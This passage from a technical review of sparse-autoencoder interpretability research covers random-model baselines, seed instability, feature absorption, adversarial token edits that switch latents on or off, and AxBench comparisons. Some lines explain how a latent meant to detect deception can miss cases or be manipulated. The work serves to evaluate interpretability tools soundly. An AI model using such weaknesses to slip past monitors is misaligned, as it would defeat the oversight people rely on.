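Heap and colleagues expected the random models' latents to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

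In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise this way. The control had high entropy in every layer because its latents responded to unrelated tokens. High entropy is therefore evidence of learning only if the latent also has a good description. In the trained Pythia-6.9B, some latents had both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. In the random versions, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

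The examples fit this pattern. In the random models, one latent's top examples all contained "trainers", another's "papers" and another's "small". A latent in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Development Authority" in passages about the economy. But entropy can fail to capture this dependence on context, because a latent that is active on "Development" only when the topic is economics could have entropy as low as one that is active on the word regardless of topic.

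### Why a random network has interpretable latents

A random network can preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = Dz

where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, its output is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same. For example, let "small" have the vector (1, 0) and "tasks" the vector (0, 1), and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). The layer turns the two vectors into (1, 3) and (2, −1). An SAE can learn these new directions, and its latents will be active on the same words as before.

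Real layers aren't linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs. SAEs could reconstruct the network's outputs from few active latents, and they did almost as well when the inputs were Gaussian noise. A random network may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues don't determine which effect explains the results for Pythia.

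If this account is right, an SAE trained on a random model describes that model correctly, and it would be a mistake, as with probes, to treat a high score as evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues make this point more clearly in the current version of their paper than in its first title, "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". They now say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

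### Replies, and an earlier experiment

People who work on SAEs made similar points about the first version in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the evaluation methods and expected the latents from random networks to be much worse. Another noted that all three example latents from the random model responded to a single token. The same commenter had found a latent that tracks a token's position in the text and argued that a random model wouldn't have one. Nobody in the thread tested this claim, and it may be wrong. Attention layers average over earlier tokens, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over few, so even a random model's activations may carry some information about position.

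The thread also mentions that Anthropic compared SAEs on trained and random networks in 2023. Its researchers shuffled the weights of a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two networks, but the random network's latents had the higher median score, because many of them responded to a single token. Among the other latents, those from the trained network scored higher. A researcher who rated latents by hand, without knowing which network they came from, also preferred the trained network's.

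The Anthropic researchers also ran a test that did distinguish the trained network from the random one. They used each latent's description to predict which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, which is chance, for the random one. The test left out the ten tokens that each latent favoured most, because the language model that wrote the descriptions had seen them. Chance accuracy is unsurprising for the random network, because its latents affect the output only through random weights.

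*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with detection instead of fuzzing. The trained model's SAEs scored slightly higher. But the random model's SAEs did better on another test, which measures whether removing a few latents damages a probe for one concept without damaging probes for others. *SAEBench* warns that such comparisons can mislead, because its tests are meant to compare SAEs trained on the same model. For example, probes on a random model are usually less accurate to begin with.

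*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores for a GPT-2 with random weights, but retraining the SAE from a different random start did not reproduce the same latents.

### Board games give a different answer

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, evaluated latents without using descriptions. They used small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. Anyone can check whether there is a knight on f3, so the researchers could measure directly whether a latent detects it.

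They used two measures. Coverage takes each fact about the board, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the results. It scores a latent by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the latent's activations that are correct and R is the share of true cases it catches. Board reconstruction uses only latents that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time, and measures how well they recover the positions of the pieces in new games. The best results were:

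| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random model's coverage may mean even less than it seems, because a latent that was always active would have an average F1 of up to about 0.08. At most 32 of the 768 possible facts about chess pieces, or about 4%, are true at once, which gives a maximum average F1 of 2 × 0.04 / 1.04.

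Heap and colleagues reply that sparse structure in text tends to match meaning, because words such as "serendipitous" are rare, whereas a useful chess concept may occur often. That may be part of the explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues also changed the measure. Auto-interpretability measures whether people can describe what a latent does, and they used coverage, which measures whether a latent does something the researcher specified in advance. A latent that is active only when the text contains the move "Nf3" would be easy to describe, so its auto-interpretability score would be high. But the knight usually stays on f3 for a while, and the latent would miss those later positions, so its F1 for detecting a knight on f3 would be low.

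*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a clear difference between trained and random language models, without using SAEs. It looked for concepts in small sets of raw activation entries. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for copies with random weights. None of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. The study used only one set of random weights per model.

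### Reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and created each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. TopK SAEs keep the 20 strongest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of 20 per activation across a batch. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries.

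They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̂ is the SAE's copy and x̄ is the average activation. They counted a true direction as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it, which would practically never happen by chance in 100 dimensions.

When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

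In a more realistic version, some directions were active in 6% of cases and others in only three cases in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common.

A figure of 7 to 9% sounds worse than it is. The frequencies span 4.3 powers of ten, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so the most common fraction q of the directions accounts for about

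1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all activity. For q = 0.08 this is 55%. These SAEs therefore found the directions responsible for about half of what happens in the data and missed a very long list of rare ones. That would still be a serious failure for someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept. The calculation also doesn't excuse the first version of the test, in which all directions were equally common.

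Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE has found the true features. But their results on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with correlated features, suggest that reconstruction is still informative. With 20 active latents, the four designs had these scores:

| Design | Explained variance | Average best cosine with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
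| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The order is the same in both columns. Explained variance ranked the designs correctly here, although a value of 0.8 went with poor recovery.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that couldn't learn properly. They restricted the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions:

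- Frozen decoder: the directions stay random, and the encoder learns as usual.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. Besides explained variance and auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues measured sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other examples, then measures how accurately a probe can predict the concept from that latent alone. Causal editing tests whether replacing some latents, selected by a training procedure, can change one fact without changing others. For example, the researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo".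 The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, the averages over three runs were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

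None of the restricted SAE variants that Korznikov and colleagues tested matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. They say that restricted SAEs "match" trained ones, citing 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, but these figures take the best variant for each measure. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, which is 0.06 behind on sparse probing.

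The fully frozen variants also reconstruct activations much worse. Their reconstruction scores were somewhat higher with JumpReLU SAEs than in the table, but still only 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions to follow the spread of the model's real activations. When they drew directions evenly from the whole space instead, the frozen BatchTopK decoder explained only 43% of the variance.

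The auto-interpretability score depends on which part of the SAE is frozen. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. The score depends on which passages activate a latent, which the encoder determines. A frozen or soft-frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a high score for these variants doesn't show that random latents are interpretable. Freezing the encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of the latents in that variant scored above 0.7, so their average could be at most about 0.79 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7).

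Some latents of the frozen encoder were still easy to describe, which isn't surprising with so many to choose from. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.02 with any given direction, but the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues explain the sparse-probing results the same way, saying that some latents in a large enough dictionary will correlate with a concept by chance.

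### How much can a soft-frozen direction learn?

A cosine of 0.8 with a random starting point may sound as though the direction is still mostly random. But a direction d of length one at that limit has the form

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. The squares add up to one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Training can choose u freely, so a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, nearly 30 times the typical chance value of 0.02.

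Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. That is correct, so a soft-frozen SAE can't copy the true features exactly. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. In the steering experiment by Luo and colleagues, vectors whose cosine with the original averaged 0.49 had 85% of its effect when both changed the output equally.

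Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Their results for BatchTopK SAEs can be set beside those for a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
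| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance and causal editing scores fall slowly as the directions become less free to move, then drop sharply when they can't move at all. A learned component of 0.31, which accounts for less than a tenth of the direction's squared length, raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69. The soft-frozen SAE therefore seems to do well because of the small part it has learned, so unlike a frozen decoder, it isn't a random baseline. Sparse probing scores don't drop in this way, which makes sense because they depend on the encoder.

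The soft-frozen SAE is probably closer to an ordinary SAE early in training. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE without restrictions, it explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end, it explained 86%. This supports their suspicion that SAEs achieve much of their reconstruction through small adjustments, though it doesn't show that the adjustments are meaningless.

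### Scores need a starting point

Small gaps are also hard to interpret without knowing what a useless SAE would score. In sparse probing, guessing scores 0.50. The trained SAE scores 0.221 above that, the frozen decoder 0.192 and the frozen encoder 0.138. The frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen encoder about 62%.

The causal-editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder in Gemma's layer 12 gains only a quarter as much as the trained SAE. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the frozen variants came close to the trained SAEs, but the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than an edit that does nothing.

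Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 significance tests for each measure across the three layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal. The prediction about random dictionaries therefore holds fairly well for sparse probing, holds for causal editing only when the directions can move, and fails for reconstruction.

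Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training the three restricted variants alongside any new design and looking at the gap on each measure separately. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applied a similar check to the measures, using photographs with human-labelled concepts. It compared trained SAEs with two baselines, an untrained SAE and random activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, an existing measure. Only TAPAScore and the study's own measures, which match latents to the labelled concepts, clearly separated the trained SAEs from both baselines.

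## Do sparse-autoencoder features survive a new seed, new data or a small change of text?

An SAE starts training from random weights, so two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. If a latent stands for something in the model, it should appear in both. It should also reappear when the SAE is trained on more text, and stay active when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.

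### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, differing only in random seed, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the latents of one SAE to those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent with a different partner so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

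Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds, and only 30% were shared for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents. Latents counted as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which isn't especially strict, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In a comparison of nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

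Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, and more between small SAEs than between large ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. With a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, as many as 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

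### What the unstable latents contribute

The same study measured the effect of removing stable and unstable latents. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction, and did much less damage than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents mostly respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

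Unstable latents from different runs also lie in similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. Suppose one SAE has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions that span the same space. But the highest cosine between latents from different sets is 2/3, so no latents count as shared between the two SAEs at a threshold of 0.7.

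To test this explanation, the researchers built artificial 32-dimensional data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowded subspaces can therefore cause instability, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause all of it in real models.

### More data and larger dictionaries

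Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose:

| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU (%) | Shared latents, BatchTopK (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4 | 2.2 |
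| 25 million | 41.1 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 47.3 | 28.9 |

With 5 million training tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, and with 25 million it was generally very close. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its latents settle. The overlap figures may even overstate how stable the latents are. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents. The SAEs probably started from the same random weights, and if so, a new seed would reduce the overlap further.

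In the GPT-2 study, the share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Dictionary size also changes which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Latents that improved the reconstruction supplied information the smaller SAE lacked, while those that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

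They found both kinds. An SAE with 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 22% higher on inputs where the "make sure" latent was active than on other inputs, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

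A different problem with large dictionaries is that their latents often combine several simpler ones. Suppose images contain three shapes in three colours. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each shape and one for each colour, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no latent for blue alone.

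Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

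### A latent that misses the word "short"

Sparsity can also leave gaps in a latent that seems to have a clear meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B in which latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But the latent is inactive on "short", even though a linear probe on the same activations detects the S. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

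A two-dimensional example shows why training produces this gap. Let the first entry of an activation stand for "starts with S" and the second for "is the word short". Most words with S then have the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). With one latent per entry, "short" activates both, for a total activity of 2. But the SAE could also learn

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with direction (1, 0)

z₂ = ReLU(√2 x₂), with direction (1, 1)/√2

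For most words with S, z is (1, 0), but for "short" it is (0, √2). The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the total activity for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favors an SAE whose first latent is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one.

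In the real SAE, latent 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before setting it to zero.

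Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure relies on thresholds they chose by inspection. It probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Ghosh and colleagues report that more training data doesn't reliably help.

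Absorption is a form of input-insensitivity, because the latent doesn't respond to some of the evidence it supposedly tracks. Someone who looks only at texts where the latent is active won't notice these failures. In monitoring, a latent that seems to detect deception could be inactive on a kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Changing one word

The prediction for manipulability was that small edits to a text would change which latents are active while the model's output stays the same. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. Their texts came from four datasets: harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science. Each edit replaced or added a single token. They measured the concept overlap, which is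 the share of the k most active latents that two texts have in common:

overlap = (number of latents in both top-k sets) / k

Edits designed to change the latents as much as possible reduced their overlap with the original text's latents to about 20 to 30%. Edits designed to make the latents resemble those of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's latents, from below 30%. Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual latents on or off, and succeeded for more than 60% of the latents they chose in most settings, and for about 90% when switching them off.

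The model's own activations seemed much more stable. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the main concept in each dataset, such as whether a request is harmful. After the edits, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

This comparison favours the activations, because a probe detects one broad concept, whereas the overlap covers all of the most active latents. A sentence can stay harmful while many of its details change, and some latents should change with them. The probes also don't measure the model's output. Li and colleagues checked the model's summaries by hand and found that they rarely reflected the edit, although they sometimes differed. The prediction therefore holds for the latents, but there is weaker evidence that the output stays the same.

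Li and colleagues also tested ordinary edits by having a language model replace one word with a synonym. The overlap fell to 66–73%, but none of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off. The tracked latents were the most or least active for each text, so the changes were probably mainly among latents close to the cut-off.

A TopK SAE keeps only the highest-scoring latents, so a small change in scores can change which ones it keeps. Suppose it keeps two latents, and three latents have scores of 5, 2.1 and 2.0. If a synonym changes the last two scores to 2.0 and 2.1, the overlap between the kept latents drops to 50%, although the scores have barely changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives a real example. In a sentence about the favourite colour of Tyka Nelson's brother, one latent ranked 128th, presumably the last place that was kept. In a paraphrase that used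 "most cherished" instead, it ranked 205th.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that adding context to a text or changing its format alters the set of active latents more than changing punctuation or substituting a word does.

Latents can still be reliable on average across many texts. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected one latent for each of five personality traits, then had a language model paraphrase all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. All five latents met the original selection criteria on the paraphrases. The latent for conscientiousness was active on 349 positive texts and 20 negative ones. The counts for openness were 208 and 113, so a latent can meet the criteria and still be a poor indicator of the trait in a single text.

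### The coffee latent and the coffin

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's best-known SAE demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using a published SAE with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more relevant to coffee. Amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

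Other latents didn't match their descriptions. One in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it would otherwise have written "coffin". The latent seems to represent the token "coff", which both words share. Similarly, a latent described as about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

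In these two cases, the description is mainly at fault. The latent's activity and its effect on the output agree, and "the token coff" would describe both. But a description written from typical examples can easily miss this, because most text with that token is about coffee.

Descriptions also failed to distinguish similar latents. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match the description of each of the five coffee-related latents in layer 18, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The intended latent responded most strongly for only two of the five sets. One of the five, described as being about drinks, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". In layer 15, a latent supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of tokens.

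Steering was sensitive to strength. At a strength of 1, a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model did not choose tennis until the strength reached 2. With a latent for coffee's effects on health, the text mentioned coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and its grammar began to break down at 8. Ronge and colleagues generated these texts with some randomness and a single fixed seed, so any small disturbance might have caused the switch to soccer. A comparison with random directions would have tested this.

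Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their results therefore show that a description can't be trusted without checking, but not how often descriptions are wrong.

### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

A steering vector has the same number of entries as an activation, so it is tempting to put one through an SAE to see which concepts it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They also put in a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts at all. The most active latents were:

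| Rank | Steering vector: latent (activity) | Zero vector: latent (activity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 (95.0) | 4888 (89.1) |
| 2 | 15603 (36.3) | 15603 (35.9) |
| 3 | 12695 (22.6) | 7589 (19.8) |
| 4 | 7589 (18.9) | 15471 (11.8) |
| 5 | 2350 (11.4) | 2350 (10.7) |

The result for the steering vector thus mostly reflects the encoder's bias. Ordinary activations share a large component regardless of the text, and its contribution to latent 4888 is strongly negative. The SAE has learned a bias of about 86 that cancels this contribution, so the latent is usually inactive. But the subtraction that produces a steering vector removes the shared component, so the bias is no longer cancelled and activates the latent. Making the vector longer doesn't help because it can't restore the missing component.

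The second problem is that SAE latents cannot take negative values. A steering vector adds some concepts and subtracts others, and 51.2% of the latents active on the contrast prompts were more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. An SAE applied to the vector sets these latents to zero, as if they were irrelevant.

Decomposing a steering vector with an SAE can also activate the wrong latent. Latent 14004 was active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 14004. The steering vector therefore points towards latent 3517, and the SAE includes latent 3517 in the decomposition.

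Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on each prompt first and subtracting afterwards. If two latents have the values (3, 0) on the positive prompt and (1, 2) on the negative one, the difference is (2, −2). This keeps the negative value and gives the SAE inputs like those it was trained on, but it combines the errors of two reconstructions, and they left testing it to future work. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains an SAE on steering vectors and leaves out the decoder's bias, so its inputs resemble its training data.

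### Maps at different scales

A defender of SAEs can reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful, and that two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

The comparison to maps works well for dictionaries of different sizes. Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic example in which a single latent for San Francisco became two in a larger SAE and eleven in a still larger one. It works less well for different seeds, because two SAEs of the same size are like two maps at the same scale that show different towns. However, the latents found with only one seed may be minor, since unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction.

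This reply works for claims that researchers can test without assuming a unique dictionary. If a latent detects a concept on new texts, or changes the model's behaviour more than suitable controls do, it doesn't matter that another SAE would have found a different one. Some findings about the model as a whole also hold even when the latents differ. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders on an image classifier, and each learned different latents. But in all of them, some classes were easier than others to disrupt by editing latents, which suggests that the difference comes mainly from the classifier.

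The reply is not a defense of the claim that an SAE lists all of a model's concepts, or that its latents are the units the model computes with. Someone who finds no latent for deception can't conclude that the model has no such concept, because another seed or a larger dictionary might contain one. The reply also doesn't justify a latent that is inactive on "short" or a description that confuses coffee with coffins, since those are errors at any scale.

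Training several SAEs and keeping the latents that recur is a partial remedy. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* built new SAEs from recurring latents, and after brief further training these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. But recurring latents can still fail to fire on some examples of their concept because of absorption. Absorption results from the sparsity penalty rather than the random seed, so the same failure could appear in every run.

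## Do the tools beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

A practical test compares how well a tool and the simplest alternative do the same task. Many of the scores discussed so far instead describe a tool's inner workings, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Casper and colleagues ran a practical test when they compared saliency maps with a blank map.

A tool can work without beating the alternatives, and it can beat them even if its explanation is false. Suppose a vector labelled "honesty" makes a model admit mistakes more often. The vector works, but it is no better than a prompt if asking the model to be honest has the same effect. The label is also wrong if the vector makes the model admit to mistakes it never made.

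### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text, and making a model include the concept in its answers. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

Most methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. The detection test also included harder texts, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F):

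steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of finetuning | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
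| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |

Because the ratings are whole numbers, an answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with an SAE got a 0 for the concept, the instruction or fluency. Prompting succeeded on at least 45% of answers. Its lead was also larger in the larger model. Prompting scored about 1.07 there and about 0.71 in the smaller model, while the usual steering vector, the difference between means, scored about the same in both.

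The two SAE rows show that the descriptions caused most of the detection problem. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best separated the training examples, instead of choosing by description, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so a latent that detects a concept well may not steer well toward it.

Linear probes show the same split more sharply. They have almost the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores. One possible reason is that a probe also has to cancel unrelated variation. Suppose the activation is (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is something else. The direction (1, −1) recovers c exactly, because (c + n) − n = c. But the concept moves the activation along (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, n. The difference between means points along (1, 0) if n has the same average in examples with and without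 the concept.

A classifier that only counts words scores 0.914 on the benchmark, so most of a probe's 0.940 could come from vocabulary. The two saliency methods do worse than guessing. Reversing the scores of gradient times input would raise its AUROC to 0.754, higher than that of the latents chosen by description.

### Better labels for latents

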